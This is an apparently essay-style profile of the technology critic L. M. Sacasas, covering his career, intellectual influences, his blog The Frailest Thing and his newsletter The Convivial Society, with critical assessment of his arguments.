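# L. M. Sacasas: from The Frailest Thing to The Convivial Society

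## Who is L. M. Sacasas, and what did he study and teach?

L. M. (Michael) Sacasas is an American essayist who writes about technology and moral life. He writes a newsletter, The Convivial Society, and before that kept a blog, The Frailest Thing, for ten years. His day job is running the Christian Study Center of Gainesville, Florida, an independent body beside the University of Florida that offers classes, talks and hospitality drawing on the Christian intellectual tradition.

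Sacasas writes about what tools do to the people who use them, and asks what sort of person the habit of using a tool produces. Evan Selinger, a philosopher at the Rochester Institute of Technology, called him "the public philosopher of technology" in an endorsement that Sacasas printed in his collection of posts, *The Best of “The Frailest Thing”*. The theologian Brad East, in *Carr, Sacasas, and eloquent reality*, puts him among the ten best living writers on technology in English. Sacasas describes his work more modestly. In *Achieving independence for the sake of mutual interdependence*, an interview with Sam, who writes the newsletter Connective Tissue, he said that he tries to lead readers to other authors, and that one of the best compliments he can get is hearing that somebody bought one of their books.

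### Theology, teaching and an unfinished doctorate

Sacasas took an MA in theological studies from Reformed Theological Seminary in 2002. He traces his interest in technology to a book he read as a theology student, *The Way of the (Modern) World* by the sociologist Craig Gay. In *What Are People For*, an interview with Zachary Davis for the magazine Wayfare, Sacasas said Gay's premise was that many Christians profess a faith but live as if they were practical atheists. Gay thought this happened because economic, political and technological arrangements train people in habits before they stop to reason about it. A common answer in the churches was instead that such people don't know enough and need better teaching.

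A chapter by Gay on science and technology led Sacasas to the historian Lewis Mumford, the philosopher Martin Heidegger, Jacques Ellul and Hannah Arendt. His motive was partly personal. He told Sam that he cared about closing the gap between his professed beliefs and his practice. Later he read *After Virtue*, in which the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre argued for a return to an ethics of virtues and practices. The book gave him another reason to care about tools, because people use them to act on their desires, and the tools in turn shape what people desire.

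His working life before Gainesville is hard to reconstruct. Cardus, a Canadian Christian think tank where he is a senior fellow, mentions in its profile, *L. M. Sacasas*, that he taught "in a variety of settings" and served as a school administrator. The profile gives no schools, subjects or years, and other biographies leave out the teaching altogether. Cardus puts both jobs "along the way", so he may have held them during his doctoral study as well as before it.

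Sacasas began his doctoral study at the University of Central Florida in 2009. He worked on the relationship between technology and society, with a focus on Arendt. He started the blog at about the same time, as a place to think out loud about his reading. His farewell post dates its start to late 2009, in his first semester, while his *About* page dates it to the summer.

Texts and Technology is a good guess for the name of his doctoral program. The University of Central Florida has a program by that name, whose students appear on its *Our Alumni* page, and his subject would fit it well. But the biographies from the study center, from Cardus and from the podcast Hidden Forces, in *Engineering Society and the Human Experience*, identify only the university.

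Sacasas did not finish his doctorate. He stopped blogging in the summer of 2015 to concentrate on his dissertation, but later wrote in his farewell post, "The dissertation was never completed." Biographies accurately say that he "was a doctoral candidate", though a hurried reader could think he holds a PhD.

During his doctoral years he also wrote for the Greystone Theological Institute, a Christian teaching institute. His posts for its website go back at least to December 2013, and one of them shows how he argues. The entrepreneur Pascal-Emmanuel Gobry had urged the church to take up technological innovation again and called the medieval monastic orders the great startups of their day. In *What Has Silicon Valley to do With Jerusalem?*, Sacasas (2014) answered that the comparison was misleading. Monks did sometimes innovate, but they subordinated technical questions to spiritual ends, and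 wealth was a constant threat to their way of life, whereas making money is near the top of a startup's priorities. When Gobry protested that he meant only the monks' daring and sense of mission, Sacasas replied that plenty of other groups would illustrate those equally well.

Greystone later made him associate fellow in ethics and culture. He held that title by mid-2020, but its starting date is unclear, and the Cardus fellowship has no published date. Greystone Theological Institute, in *The Christian and Technology Criticism*, also describes him as a founding board member. The study center's staff page lists Greystone, a senior fellowship at the Trinity Forum (which hosts talks and readings) and a contributing editorship at Comment magazine, but not Cardus. In *Mere Fidelity* (November 2017), Mere Orthodoxy introduced him as director of a Center for the Study of Ethics and Technology,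 a post missing from the later biographies.

### The Christian Study Center of Gainesville

Christian study centers serve secular campuses without belonging to them. According to *A List of Christian Study Centers Serving State and Private Secular Universities*, in Christian Scholar's Review, they have no single model but share a belief that the university's own intellectual work is worth supporting. The first ones opened beside the University of Virginia in 1975 and at Berkeley in 1977. *Who We Are*, by the Consortium of Christian Study Centers, counts 36 of them in the United States and Britain.

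The consortium dates the Gainesville center to 2000, when Jay and Laura Lynch launched it. Richard Horner, an intellectual historian, came from the University of Virginia in 2001 as its first director. The center holds to the early creeds of the church but invites people who don't share them to lecture. It has also run Pascal's Coffeehouse since 2004. The Christian Study Center estimates that hundreds of students, faculty and professionals visit every day, though many presumably come for the coffee. The center offers reading groups, classes, lectures, noon prayer, and fellows programs for faculty and for the baristas, and its kitchen feeds more than 120 people a week. "Technology & the Human" is one of its seven standing areas of inquiry.

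Sacasas joined the Christian Study Center as associate director in July 2019, according to his biography in the Greystone Theological Institute's *The Promises and Perils of Christian Discourse*. *Michael Sacasas*, an undated note from the Christian teaching organization Ligonier, adds that he was responsible for educational programming. In November 2021, Anabel White's *Executive Director Search* (2021) advertised for the center's second executive director. Horner retired in 2022, and by March 2023 the center's podcast, *For Your Consideration* (2023), was introducing Sacasas as "our director". He most likely took over in 2022, when Horner left.

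The Christian Study Center's *Fall Programs* (2026) lists an opening lecture by Sacasas on August 27 about "refugia of the soul", meaning places of shelter and renewal in unsettled times. From September 2 to November 11, he taught the director's class, called "You Are Not a Machine", for fifty minutes around noon on Wednesdays. Its subtitle described it as "soulcraft" for a culture given to self-optimization. The spring class had read the first five chapters of Genesis to consider what human beings are for. He also spoke about AI to a conference of Florida judges that spring, according to the center's *Reflections from the Hospitality Team* (2026).

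On September 10 he and the assistant director, Joshua Perlin, led an evening called "Why Read?", the second of the center's Convivium dinners, after one in the spring about work and vocation. The Christian Study Center's *Convivium* announcement offered the first twenty people to register a free meal and two hours of conversation, with a few short readings emailed beforehand. Sacasas likes such slow ways of spreading ideas, for reasons he found mostly in a handful of twentieth-century writers.

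### The thinkers he draws on

Jacques Ellul (1912–1994) was a French sociologist and lay theologian, best known in English for *The Technological Society*. His central term is technique, which means all the methods a society adopts because they are the most efficient. Technique includes machines such as the stopwatch, but also timed work routines and sales scripts. Ellul worried that once efficiency becomes the test for everything, other reasons for doing a thing in a certain way stop counting.

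Sacasas's 2013 essay on the clock for Greystone is a good illustration, although it never mentions Ellul. Monks probably devised the mechanical clock to keep regular hours of prayer. Centuries later Frederick Taylor, the founder of "scientific management", timed factory workers with a stopwatch. Productivity apps now time the rest of life, down to the power nap of exactly twenty minutes. The monks intended none of this, and Sacasas concludes that using a tool can have consequences regardless of what it is used for. His quick history leaves out the employers who chose to time their workers and profited from it. His narrower point still holds, since employers could hardly have timed anyone without the clock.

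Sacasas took the word "convivial" from Ivan Illich (1926–2002), a Catholic priest and social critic who learned from Ellul. In *Tools for Conviviality* (1973), Illich used "tools" broadly, to include schools and hospitals. Convivial tools are ones that people can use for their own purposes without coming to depend on the institutions that supply them. In the interview with Sam, Sacasas gives the example of finding one's way around a city. Using a map and compass takes effort, but it makes people better at navigating. GPS makes each trip easier, but after enough trips many drivers can't cross their own town without it.

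Illich also held that tools and institutions help people up to a certain scale, and past that threshold begin to work against their own purpose. Schooling, an example Sacasas takes from Illich's *Deschooling Society*, shows this more clearly than GPS, which makes drivers dependent but still gets them where they are going. Schools are meant to help people learn, but as schooling expands, students come to mistake the diploma for the competence, employers ask for higher degrees, and people spend more years acquiring what Sacasas calls "a piece of paper that gives us entry". Illich wanted people to be capable so that they could help each other, rather than to make them ruggedly self-reliant. He thought that professional services had taken over much of what neighbors used to do, such as burying the dead.

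Media ecology is the study of media as environments that shape how people perceive, think and live together. Sacasas learned it from Marshall McLuhan, the Jesuit scholar Walter Ong and the critic Neil Postman. When a new medium enters a society, everything else has to adjust, much as it does when a new species enters an ecosystem. Sacasas thinks the Amish deliberate as a community before adopting a new tool because they understand this.

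His best example of the effect on perception is the phone camera. He told Davis that a person out walking with a phone starts to see things as possible pictures to post, even if the phone stays in the pocket. Ong's influence shows more in the historical comparisons. In one of the nine theses on digital culture that he posted near the end of the blog's run, Sacasas writes that freedom meant conforming to the community's standards in oral societies and choosing for oneself in print culture, and that in digital culture it means relief from having to choose. This thesis is memorable but very hard to test, unlike the claim about the camera, which anyone can check on a walk.

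Sacasas's doctoral work centered on Hannah Arendt (1906–1975), a German-born political theorist who gave him a way of approaching technology more than a theory of it. He often returns to her proposal, from *The Human Condition*, that we "think what we are doing". He takes this to rule out both reflexive hostility to new devices and unthinking adoption of them. He adds that thinking takes time and other people, and that modern technology tends to leave people short of both. When someone at a conference asked him to name an ideal technology, he was thinking of Arendt and said the table. It gathers people while keeping them distinct from one another, and it gives them somewhere to talk and eat.

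Sacasas also takes from Arendt the idea of the world as a gift. Arendt, who was not religious in his sense, wrote of a gift from nowhere. Sacasas believes that it comes from God, and he draws conclusions that Arendt's version alone would not support. He told Davis that creation is good and so is the human body, including its limits. He thinks people flourish within those limits and that it is a mistake to treat them as faults for engineers to remove. A reader without his faith can still accept much of what he writes about clocks, cameras and GPS. Such a reader will find it harder to accept that limits are good without knowing which limits he means, because nearly everybody is glad to see some of them, like disease, pushed back.

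## What was The Frailest Thing, and which of its ideas lasted?

Sacasas tried out many of these ideas on his blog, The Frailest Thing. He took the title from Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century mathematician and religious writer, who said that only life stands between us and heaven or hell, and that life is "the frailest thing in the world".

### Ten years of posts

Sacasas dates the blog differently in different places, partly because he started it twice. His first version, on another platform in September 2009, "never quite got off the ground", as he recalled in a June 2011 post, *My Year, More or Less, in Blogging*. He opened the site that readers came to know on June 2, 2010. Doctoral coursework had taken him away from classroom teaching for the first time in ten years, and he wanted to keep teaching in some form. In *Writing, Academic and Otherwise*, he said he aimed to make the work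 of academics and critics understandable to other people without dumbing it down.

Sacasas's early posts covered varied subjects. He wrote about whether sport is a religion, and discussed technology through Hephaestus, the lame Greek god of metalworking. In the most popular post of the first year, he used Kurt Vonnegut's story "Harrison Bergeron" to discuss digital distraction. Many strangers found the blog by searching for Don Draper, the hero of the television series *Mad Men*. After a few months, though, Sacasas was writing mostly about technology, reading and memory, because he was studying them for his degree. Some of the authors he discussed commented on the blog. One was Adam Thierer, a technology policy scholar at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, who argued amicably with him for years.

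In 2013 Sacasas gathered 46 of the posts into an e-book, *The Tourist and the Pilgrim*, with modest hopes that it would help pay for graduate school. He was already posting less that year, and in *Rethinking My Online Presence for 2014* he resolved to put more into the site and less into social media. Sacasas (2019) thought the blog peaked in the summer of 2015, just before he stopped to work on his dissertation, though he gave no readership figures. He revived it in 2016 with less time and energy, and felt that it had barely kept going since. He announced its end in "The Frailest Thing Is Dead", posted on Thanksgiving Day, November 28, 2019. By then most of his writing was going into the newsletter.

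Sacasas then collected what he thought worth keeping in a second e-book, *The Frailest Thing: Ten Years of Thinking About the Meaning of Technology*. Its 100 entries are a little over a tenth of what he had written, so he had averaged nearly two posts a week for a decade. Readers could pay what they liked for it, including nothing.

Nicholas Carr, who wrote *The Shallows*, called Sacasas "one of the most penetrating and stimulating critics of digital technology". Evan Selinger said the blog had shaped how he and many others made sense of technological change, and praised it for avoiding the outrage and snark of most online commentary. Both men were endorsing a book, and Sacasas had thanked them for their support in the earlier e-book. In *Endings and Edges*, a reader who was not writing an endorsement also counted the blog among his major influences on the subject.

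### The Borg Complex

In June 2012 Sacasas read in an article that religious institutions must adapt to new communication technologies or die. This reminded him of the Borg, the half-machine aliens in *Star Trek* who tell their victims that resistance is futile. He began to call this way of talking a "Borg Complex". In *Borg Complex: A Primer* (2013), he defined the term to cover technologists, writers and pundits who say or assume that resisting a technology is futile, whether they are thrilled, resigned or angry about it.

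The primer lists eight symptoms, which can appear singly or together:

- making grand claims for a technology without supporting them
- using "Luddite" as a casual slur, with no regard for who the Luddites were
- mentioning real concerns only to brush them aside
- treating caution as nostalgia
- stating flatly that everyone will have to adapt
- predicting a bleak future for those who refuse
- showing contempt for past cultural achievements
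- bringing up history only to dismiss present worries

Sacasas found many cases of the complex. Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, wrote that automation would replace 70 percent of existing occupations before the end of the century, and that "robot replacement is just a matter of time". Sacasas called him cheery, utopian and not very militant, and supposed that this was the best form the complex could take. Phil Libin, who ran the software company Evernote, predicted that in as little as three years it would seem "barbaric" to go without glasses like Google Glass, which put information in front of the wearer's eyes. Evernote was planning for such products at the time, and Sacasas pointed to the marketing motive.

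The diagnosis cannot refute a prediction. Libin's failed because hardly anyone was wearing the glasses when 2016 came, and Kelly's still has most of a century to run. The social theorist Nathan Jurgenson raised this point with Sacasas by sending him a remark by the writer Clay Shirky, who thought that online courses had already changed higher education permanently, and asking, "Is he wrong?" In one of the case files he posted on The Frailest Thing, Sacasas answered "maybe" and accepted that the diagnosis doesn't show whether a claim will come true.

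Sacasas objected to calling technologies "inevitable" because people remember the ones that succeeded, tell their history as if they had to succeed, and forget the supposedly inevitable ones that never happened. Years later, in *Manufactured Inevitability and the Need for Courage*, he cited in support the historian Thomas Misa, who observed that the alternatives a society passed over tend to drop out of the record. Confident predictions can also help to bring about what they predict. Sacasas discussed Nathan Harden's claim that half of America's colleges would disappear within fifty years and that nothing could stop it. If enough trustees believed Harden and stopped investing in classrooms, some colleges would close because of that belief.

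The charge criticizes a way of arguing. It works best against someone who offers inevitability in place of reasons, and badly against Shirky, who may have honestly concluded from the evidence that the change was permanent. Sacasas allows for gloomy and resigned forms of the complex, so almost anyone who makes a confident forecast of this kind could have it. Applying the label doesn't by itself show that the forecaster overlooked anything.

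In a 2015 post on The Frailest Thing, Sacasas responded to the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who had linked to an interview with Carr and mocked it as a complaint that technology was "ruining life as we know it". Sacasas quoted the interview, in which Carr asked how computers could complement human expertise and hoped that the latest tools might "make us better people". Readers could see from the quotations that Andreessen had misdescribed Carr.

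Sacasas also separated what people come to accept from what is good for them. *Don't Worry, You'll Get Used To It* discusses a doctored picture of a baby wearing Google Glass. Even if everyone got used to such scenes, that wouldn't prove the early worries misguided, because people might have had good moral reservations and gradually forgotten them.

In a list of advice for technology writers, Sacasas repeated that getting used to a change doesn't show it was harmless. Thierer (2014), in *A Short Response to Michael Sacasas on Advice for Tech Writers*, agreed, but wrote that people have adapted to unsettling technologies again and again, and that somebody ought to study how they do it. He thought that living through such changes, mistakes included, teaches people things they could not learn otherwise.

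In *A Reply to Adam Thierer*, Sacasas welcomed the research program. He could name good histories of single technologies, such as the telephone, but no general theory of how societies absorb new ones. He had a reservation, though, about who does the learning. Although people can learn a lot from a tragedy, he would not choose one for himself or impose one on others. He argued that new technologies often put the risk on people who never agreed to it and who stand to gain the least. This seems right, and it is a difficulty for Thierer's case, because the "we" who muddle through may not include everyone who was harmed.

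Sacasas made another argument in *How (Not) to Learn From the History of Technology*, a reply to a *Wired* article by Zachary Karabell. Karabell had placed worries about children and smartphones in a long line of alarms going back to Plato's warning about writing. Sacasas argued that if a technology does turn out well, the people who complained about it probably deserve part of the credit. He thought writers who expect society to right itself should therefore welcome critics, but found that critics mostly annoyed them.

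### The forty-one questions

In November 2014 Om Malik, the founder of the technology news site Gigaom, wrote that people in his industry did not understand the moral side of their work, and that it was time to add a moral dimension to their products. Sacasas answered in *Do Artifacts Have Ethics?* (2014) that products already have a moral dimension, whether or not their makers notice it. His title adapts a question from the political theorist Langdon Winner, who had asked whether artifacts have politics and concluded that they do.

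Sacasas begins with a hammer, which its owner can use to build a house or bash somebody's head in. On a common view, the only moral question is which of these the owner does. Sacasas thinks that is a fair question, but also asks how holding a hammer leads people to see what is around them and what it makes them feel. Most owners will never attack anyone with a hammer, but they all pick up whatever habits come with using one, and a test for misuse doesn't detect those habits.

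Sacasas's list of forty-one questions opens with "What sort of person will the use of this technology make of me?" Several of the next ones are about habits, the experience of time and place, and what the user will notice or ignore. Others are about what the technology required of other people, animals and the earth. The last is whether users can be held responsible for what the technology lets them do, and whether they would feel better if they couldn't be.

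The post has no worked example beyond the hammer, but a video doorbell makes a good one. It films whoever comes to the door and sends an alert to the owner's phone. Judged by its uses, it is good for catching parcel thieves and bad for spying on the neighbors. A few of the forty-one questions bring out more than that:

- *What will it encourage me to notice?* Strangers, mainly. An owner who used to be unaware of most passers-by may now get an alert about each one.
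- *What feelings does it generate in me toward others?* Possibly suspicion, since the owner bought it to look out for intruders. It could also be relief, for somebody who lives alone.
- *What does it require of people who have to deal with me?* A courier can't deliver a parcel without appearing on camera.
- *What risks does it entail for others, and have they consented?* The company may store the footage, and nobody asked the courier or the child next door.
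- *What if everyone used it as I do?* Cameras would record the whole street all day, although no one had ever decided that they should.

Answering the questions doesn't produce a verdict, because the list has no rule for weighing a frail person's relief against a courier's privacy. Some of the answers are also guesses about psychology that would need evidence. A researcher could find out whether these doorbells make their owners more suspicious, but an owner who only reflected on it could easily get it wrong. Sacasas claimed only that the questions were a start. He later thought of two more, after reading about a company that offered to match roommates by their DNA: what does my use of a technology assume about human nature, and what does it lead me to assume?

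The list of questions has lasted. Sacasas reprinted it more than six years later in *The Questions Concerning Technology*, an issue of his newsletter, where he mentioned that some developers and programmers had told him they printed it out for their workspaces. The issue misdates the original post to 2016. According to *41 Questions We Should Ask Ourselves About the Technology We Use*, on the blog kottke.org, he also went through some of the questions with the journalist Ezra Klein on Klein's podcast. When asked what other people and the earth had to supply for him to use a technology, Sacasas talked about the tablet on his couch, whose materials may come from mines with inhumane working conditions.

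### Why We Can't Have Humane Technology

A household could work through all forty-one questions and get rid of its doorbell camera, but its members would still have to walk past everyone else's. Sacasas took up this problem of scale in 2018, when former employees of Facebook and Google were calling for more ethical design and some of them had formed the Center for Humane Technology. In *Why We Can't Have Humane Technology*, he predicted that all such efforts would fail because there is "no robust public consensus about either human flourishing or ethical norms".

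He had made part of the argument in *One Does Not Simply Add Ethics To Technology*, where he asked whose ethics the designers were supposed to add. He suggested that people like to think of technology as neutral partly because it spares them from arguing over that question. By 2018 he saw a vicious circle in which technology spreads more or less unchecked because people share no account of the good life, and its spread makes such an account harder to believe in. Communities that do share one can still talk seriously about which tools to accept. "When technology was local, people ruled," he wrote, adapting a line by the poet W. H. Auden. But modern systems cross communities and countries, and local customs can't keep up with them.

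This argument rests on a claim about politics. A liberal society tries not to take sides on how people should live, and Sacasas thinks technology fills that gap because it trains people's bodies, habits and desires without ever stating a view of what a human being is. He says it still implies that human nature can be reshaped without limit, so that people can always adapt to the next system. He was careful not to call the reformers insincere or their work useless, but he complained that they seemed to know little about earlier critics of technology.

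Some people in the humane technology movement, which Sacasas was criticizing, accepted his argument. In *What it means to be human*, a member of the movement's online forum quoted a magazine essay that repeated the argument, and agreed that perhaps there is no shared vision of human flourishing.

The writers Ben Tarnoff and Moira Weigel had attacked the Center for Humane Technology on different grounds. They argued that humans have always been "cyborgs", shaped by their tools, so it makes no sense to talk of bringing technology back into line with humanity. Sacasas replied in *Cyborg Discourse is Useless* that this doesn't help anyone judge a particular device. A blogger at Patheos, a website about religion, defended the idea, arguing that we can learn how to live with new tools from the long history of humans and tools evolving together. This doesn't really meet the objection, because that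 history includes weapons as well as cooking pots, and somebody still has to decide which parts of it to continue.

A policy analyst made a more damaging reply in *An Esoteric Reading of LM Sacasas* (2019), on the Technology Liberation Front, a blog that opposes government control of the internet. Sacasas had written in a later post that no moral community exists to deliberate about technology, which leaves only individual choice and state regulation. The analyst objected that such a community seems to be missing only if one first imagines a single "we" that ought to deliberate. Meanwhile, smaller groups get results. Mothers organized a campaign and Facebook changed its policy on breastfeeding photos. Civil liberties groups sue technology platforms, and reporters have forced Facebook and Google to change their practices.

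The mothers did not have to agree with Facebook about the good life to win, and drivers with very different ideas of how to live have accepted seat belts. Sacasas could answer that seat belts made driving safer without anyone deciding how much of life should depend on cars, which is the kind of decision he was asking about. That is a good answer, but it narrows the claim in his post. People who disagree about human flourishing can still fix harms that nearly all of them recognize, so his argument applies only where they disagree about what a technology is for.

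## How did the magazine essays and The Convivial Society follow from the blog?

As the blog slowed down, Sacasas began writing longer essays for The New Atlantis, a journal of technology and society. It published four of them between spring 2018 and winter 2020. According to the author notes, in 2018 and early 2019 he was teaching in Winter Park, Florida, and directing the Center for the Study of Ethics and Technology. The center belonged to the Greystone Theological Institute.

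### Facebook and the tech backlash

The first essay, *The Tech Backlash We Really Need* (2018), came out in the spring, after Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, testified to Congress. The consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had harvested the data of more than 87 million Facebook users under false pretenses, and Facebook had lost $75 billion in market value in a week. Sacasas predicted that that year's scandals would leave the industry stronger, because critics were complaining about accidents and misuse. He thought a technology matters most when it works as intended and people have stopped noticing it. He had made the same point about the hammer in the post with the forty-one questions.

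Members of Congress asked Zuckerberg how Facebook protected its users' data. Sacasas wrote that nobody seemed worried about political campaigns using such data to steer voters in the first place. Even if Facebook solved every privacy problem, someone would still have to ask what kind of argument the platforms encourage and what sort of citizens people become by using them every day.

To explain why such backlashes fade, he borrowed a phrase from Lewis Mumford, who warned in 1964 of a "magnificent bribe". In Mumford's account, modern technology gives ordinary people food, transport, medical care and entertainment in quantities that even the rich used to lack. In return, they must want only what the system provides, and take all of it. The campaign to delete Facebook accounts seemed to support Mumford's view. In a survey of 1,000 Americans, nine percent claimed to have left, and a reporter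 extrapolated this to 19 million people. Sacasas pointed out that the survey included no question about when they left or whether the scandal was the reason, and that the number of American users had apparently risen.

The bribe plausibly explains why people stay, but an observer can't tell a user who took it from one who weighed the drawbacks and stayed for good reasons. Sacasas supported regulation where it would help, and beyond that he asked only for a more sustained reconsideration of how people live with technology.

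Sacasas wrote more about what Facebook does to its users in the next issue, dated summer/fall 2018. *How Facebook Deforms Us* reviews *Antisocial Media* by Siva Vaidhyanathan, a media scholar at the University of Virginia. Vaidhyanathan thought that Facebook "cannot be reformed at the edges", but he was staying on it. He hoped that stronger schools, libraries and universities, together with better civic norms, would eventually limit its role. Sacasas agreed with the criticism and concluded that, if it was right, the plan would probably fail, because the people who would have to rebuild the norms are the ones whose habits Facebook is shaping.

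Sacasas draws on Aristotle's account of how repeated actions become habits, habits become inclinations, and inclinations settle into virtues or vices. The review's main example is privacy. Few people ever had a theory of privacy, but people used to share a sense of what to keep to themselves. Sacasas thinks that electronic and digital media have worn this sense away, and that people who have learned to crave publicity are unlikely to restore it.

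He admitted that he had joined Facebook in 2007 and still had an account, mainly for self-promotion, though even that had come to feel like a moral compromise. His own history counts against his boldest claim, that the medium will remake its users however carefully they post. He and Vaidhyanathan both used Facebook for a decade and became critics of it, so some users can evidently still judge the habits they form there.

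The review ends with a story about an Amish man on a bus full of tourists. He asks who owns a television, and they all raise their hands. Most also think their children would be better off without one, but no one raises a hand when he asks who will get rid of it. Sacasas takes the story to mean that the Amish still have strong norms because they were willing to give things up for them. He thought it could only help if more people walked away from Facebook.

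### Speech, writing and the posted word

By the following spring he was less hopeful about walking away. He wrote *The Inescapable Town Square* (2019) for a symposium on the ruin of public discourse online. The journal released the symposium on May 8, as he told his blog's readers in *Symposium on Social Media*. His essay for the symposium relies on Walter Ong's comparison of speech and writing. In a society without writing, people talk to listeners in front of them. Tempers rise, but each side can see the other's face, and the words are gone once spoken. Writers work alone, with time to cool down and choose their words, and what they write lasts.

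Sacasas argues that social media combines the weaknesses of speech and writing and loses their strengths. Replies come quickly, so a quarrel gets as heated as a face-to-face argument, but without faces or tones of voice to moderate it. Posts disappear from view almost as quickly as spoken words, but they stay in a database, where an opponent can find one years later and bring it back without its context.

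Sacasas contrasts President Trump on social media with President Truman, who he says wrote angry letters to his critics and never sent them. The contrast is a little too neat, because Truman did send one in 1950, telling a music critic who had panned his daughter's singing that he would need a new nose. Still, Truman had to find an envelope and a stamp first, which is roughly Sacasas's point. The theory explains quarrels between strangers well, but it explains less about the many people who use the same platforms to swap recipes and congratulate relatives.

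Sacasas concludes that people can no longer simply leave the public square, because its controversies surround them and never properly end. This is hard to reconcile with his advice about Facebook a few months earlier, unless quitting protects a person's own habits but doesn't shield them from the effects of other people's habits.

### The Analog City and the Digital City

The fourth essay, *The Analog City and the Digital City* (2020), is the most ambitious. It began as the keynote lecture at a conference on American democracy in the internet age, which The New Atlantis hosted with a center at the Catholic University of America. Its framework comes from *The City of God*, in which the early Christian bishop Augustine described two communities, the faithful and the faithless. They use the same roads and markets and fight in the same armies, but they have different loyalties. Sacasas suggests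 that people whose habits come from print and broadcasting (the Analog City) and people whose habits come from the internet (the Digital City) now share public life in much the same way. He finds parts of himself in both groups.

Fact-checking is his first example of a clash between them. After the 2016 election many observers wanted more of it, but Sacasas considers it an Analog City remedy. Where information is scarce, people tend to believe what they hear, and where it is abundant they grow skeptical. Once it is practically unlimited, anyone can find facts to support any view, and people begin to doubt that there is any truth to find. Another fact check then just adds more information, and he thinks it may sometimes make matters worse. Sacasas cites no tests of whether corrections change people's minds.

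He then goes through several habits of mind that he thinks the older political order relied on, starting with free speech. Printed words stay still while readers judge them, so it was easy to believe that truth would win and that letting everybody speak was fairly harmless. Online, words act on people at once, as they did in oral societies. In Genesis, Isaac cannot take back the blessing that Jacob tricked him into giving, and Sacasas says people raised on print have trouble seeing why not. He expects people who experience words as actions to be quicker to want moderators.

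Sacasas takes his account of the self from the philosopher Charles Taylor, who holds that modern people have a "buffered" self, closed to outside powers, whereas people in earlier ages had a "porous" one, open to spirits and curses. Sacasas thinks software is making people porous again. When an algorithm turns someone down for a loan or a job interview, with no explanation and little chance of appeal, that person is at the mercy of a power they can't see or control. He expects such people to seek protection in a group and to care a great deal about the group's purity.

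Members of online communities share time but not place, so a citizen's loyalty to a nation competes with attachments to people around the world. Memory changes too. People record more of their lives than ever but seldom look back at those records, and they lose track of their own history.

Finally, Sacasas argues that social media leads people to stop trusting universities, courts and the press to be neutral, even though nobody has refuted the case for these institutions. Social media brings many small groups into contact without giving them anything in common. It also makes everybody aware of how much work goes into managing an image, so an appeal to the common good sounds like more self-promotion.

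This step is the easiest to challenge, because Americans' trust in their federal government fell steeply between the mid-1960s and the late 1970s, long before social media. Vietnam and Watergate had given them good reasons. Sacasas could reply that television began the change, since he describes digital media as intensifying what broadcasting started. But then he would need to separate the effects of a medium from the effects of the events people saw on it, and he doesn't offer a way to do so. He does warn against "crassly deterministic just-so stories" and accepts that economics and ideology matter too.

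Sacasas expects governments and companies to make up for the lack of trust by managing people with algorithms, and people to break down or revolt under this management. The essay still ends with some hope that people who have lost their illusions about perfect systems may rediscover that they need to be good.

A much shorter version of some of this had already appeared on the blog in *Nine Theses Regarding the Culture of Digital Media*, which Sacasas posted on November 25, 2019, three days before he announced the blog's end. Most of the theses compare oral, print and digital culture, with about a sentence on each. The eighth makes the argument about fact-checking without mentioning fact-checkers, and ends in "epistemic nihilism". The ninth is "All information is now disinformation." In the essay he added "potentially", which makes the claim much easier to defend, since the original would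 have to cover even bus timetables and the thesis itself.

The third thesis, that people prize honor in oral societies, civility in print culture and shamelessness in digital media, has no real counterpart in the essay. The sixth, about freedom as relief from having to choose, carries over mostly in a warning Sacasas quotes from Ivan Illich, who feared that people in programmed environments would stop governing themselves and "demand to be managed". Sacasas also added Augustine's two cities, Taylor's porous self and the competition between national and online loyalties, which turned a set of remarks about culture into an argument about politics.

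He seems not to have written for the journal since. His author page at The New Atlantis lists only these four essays.

### Other magazines

In 2018 and 2019 Sacasas also wrote the essays "The Easy Way Out", "Always On" and "Personal Panopticons" for Real Life, a magazine about internet culture that lost its funding in 2022. For The Hedgehog Review he wrote *Technoculture and the Plausibility of Unbelief* (2023), which ties the rise of unbelief to the experience of living in urban and industrial surroundings. This is close to the idea in Craig Gay's book that had drawn him to the subject as a theology student. More recently he has written about beauty, wonder and faith for Inkwell, in "Do You Still Look at the Stars?", and about AI for Comment.

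### The newsletter

Sacasas announced The Convivial Society in *Coming Soon*, a blog post of February 3, 2018, and planned to send the first issue late the following week. He was giving up the blog's Facebook page and cutting back on Twitter, where he had caught himself assuming that knowing about a technology's bad effects made him immune to them. He still wanted to reach readers, and a newsletter appealed to him as "a simple, non-coercive tool" that keeps arriving until the reader no longer wants it. The blog and the newsletter ran side by side for nearly two years.

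The title *The Convivial Society* combines those of Jacques Ellul's *The Technological Society* and Illich's *Tools for Conviviality*. Sacasas valued Ellul for his thorough criticism of a society given over to technique, and Illich for helping readers imagine tools that serve more humane ends. He thought technology criticism urgently needed both.

The newsletter is now on Substack, an email publishing platform. Sacasas probably moved it there around 2020, since he began to include audio versions that year. He reached volume seven in 2026, so the numbering also starts in 2020 if each volume covers a year.

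Sacasas first planned the newsletter as a mix of news items, essays, links to the blog and readings from older critics. Most issues are now essays, sometimes with links at the end or a passage from one of his favorite authors at the top. *The Digitized Culture Wars*, for example, opens with a passage from Illich. He tries out smaller ideas in short posts under the heading "Is this anything?"

"Taking Stock of Our Technological Liturgies" (September 2022) is a good example of the longer essays. A liturgy is the set order of words and gestures in public worship. Sacasas observes that some informal churches think they have no liturgy, although their services follow a pattern, and he suggests that people who use phones and computers have unnoticed liturgies too. When he got stuck on a sentence, his hands would move to open Twitter. He thought this happened because he had trained his will to want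 the distraction, not because his willpower was weak. In the same way, a person who adopts every device that saves time may find it harder to be patient. This is a guess about psychology, like some answers to the forty-one questions, but readers can partly check it by watching what their own hands do.

The audio versions became irregular in mid-2022 and stopped in 2023. When Sacasas resumed them that August, he told subscribers, some of whom had wrongly assumed a technical problem, that he had let the recordings lapse because they were "a ball I could drop" without much else going wrong.

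Nearly all the writing is free, and readers who value it and can afford to pay support it voluntarily. A paid subscription cost $45 a year in 2024. Usually only paying subscribers can comment, and subscribers also have occasional discussion threads and reading groups.

At that time Sacasas was promising two or three main issues a month. The directory Reletter, which counts 192 issues in all, describes the newsletter as weekly, but it has appeared less often than that. In *Do Not Resign From Life* (2026), only the third numbered issue of its volume, he admitted that the gaps "have been longer than I'd hoped". He compared writing to going to the gym, which gets harder the longer one stays away, and said he was sending a short post to restart the habit.

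### Readers

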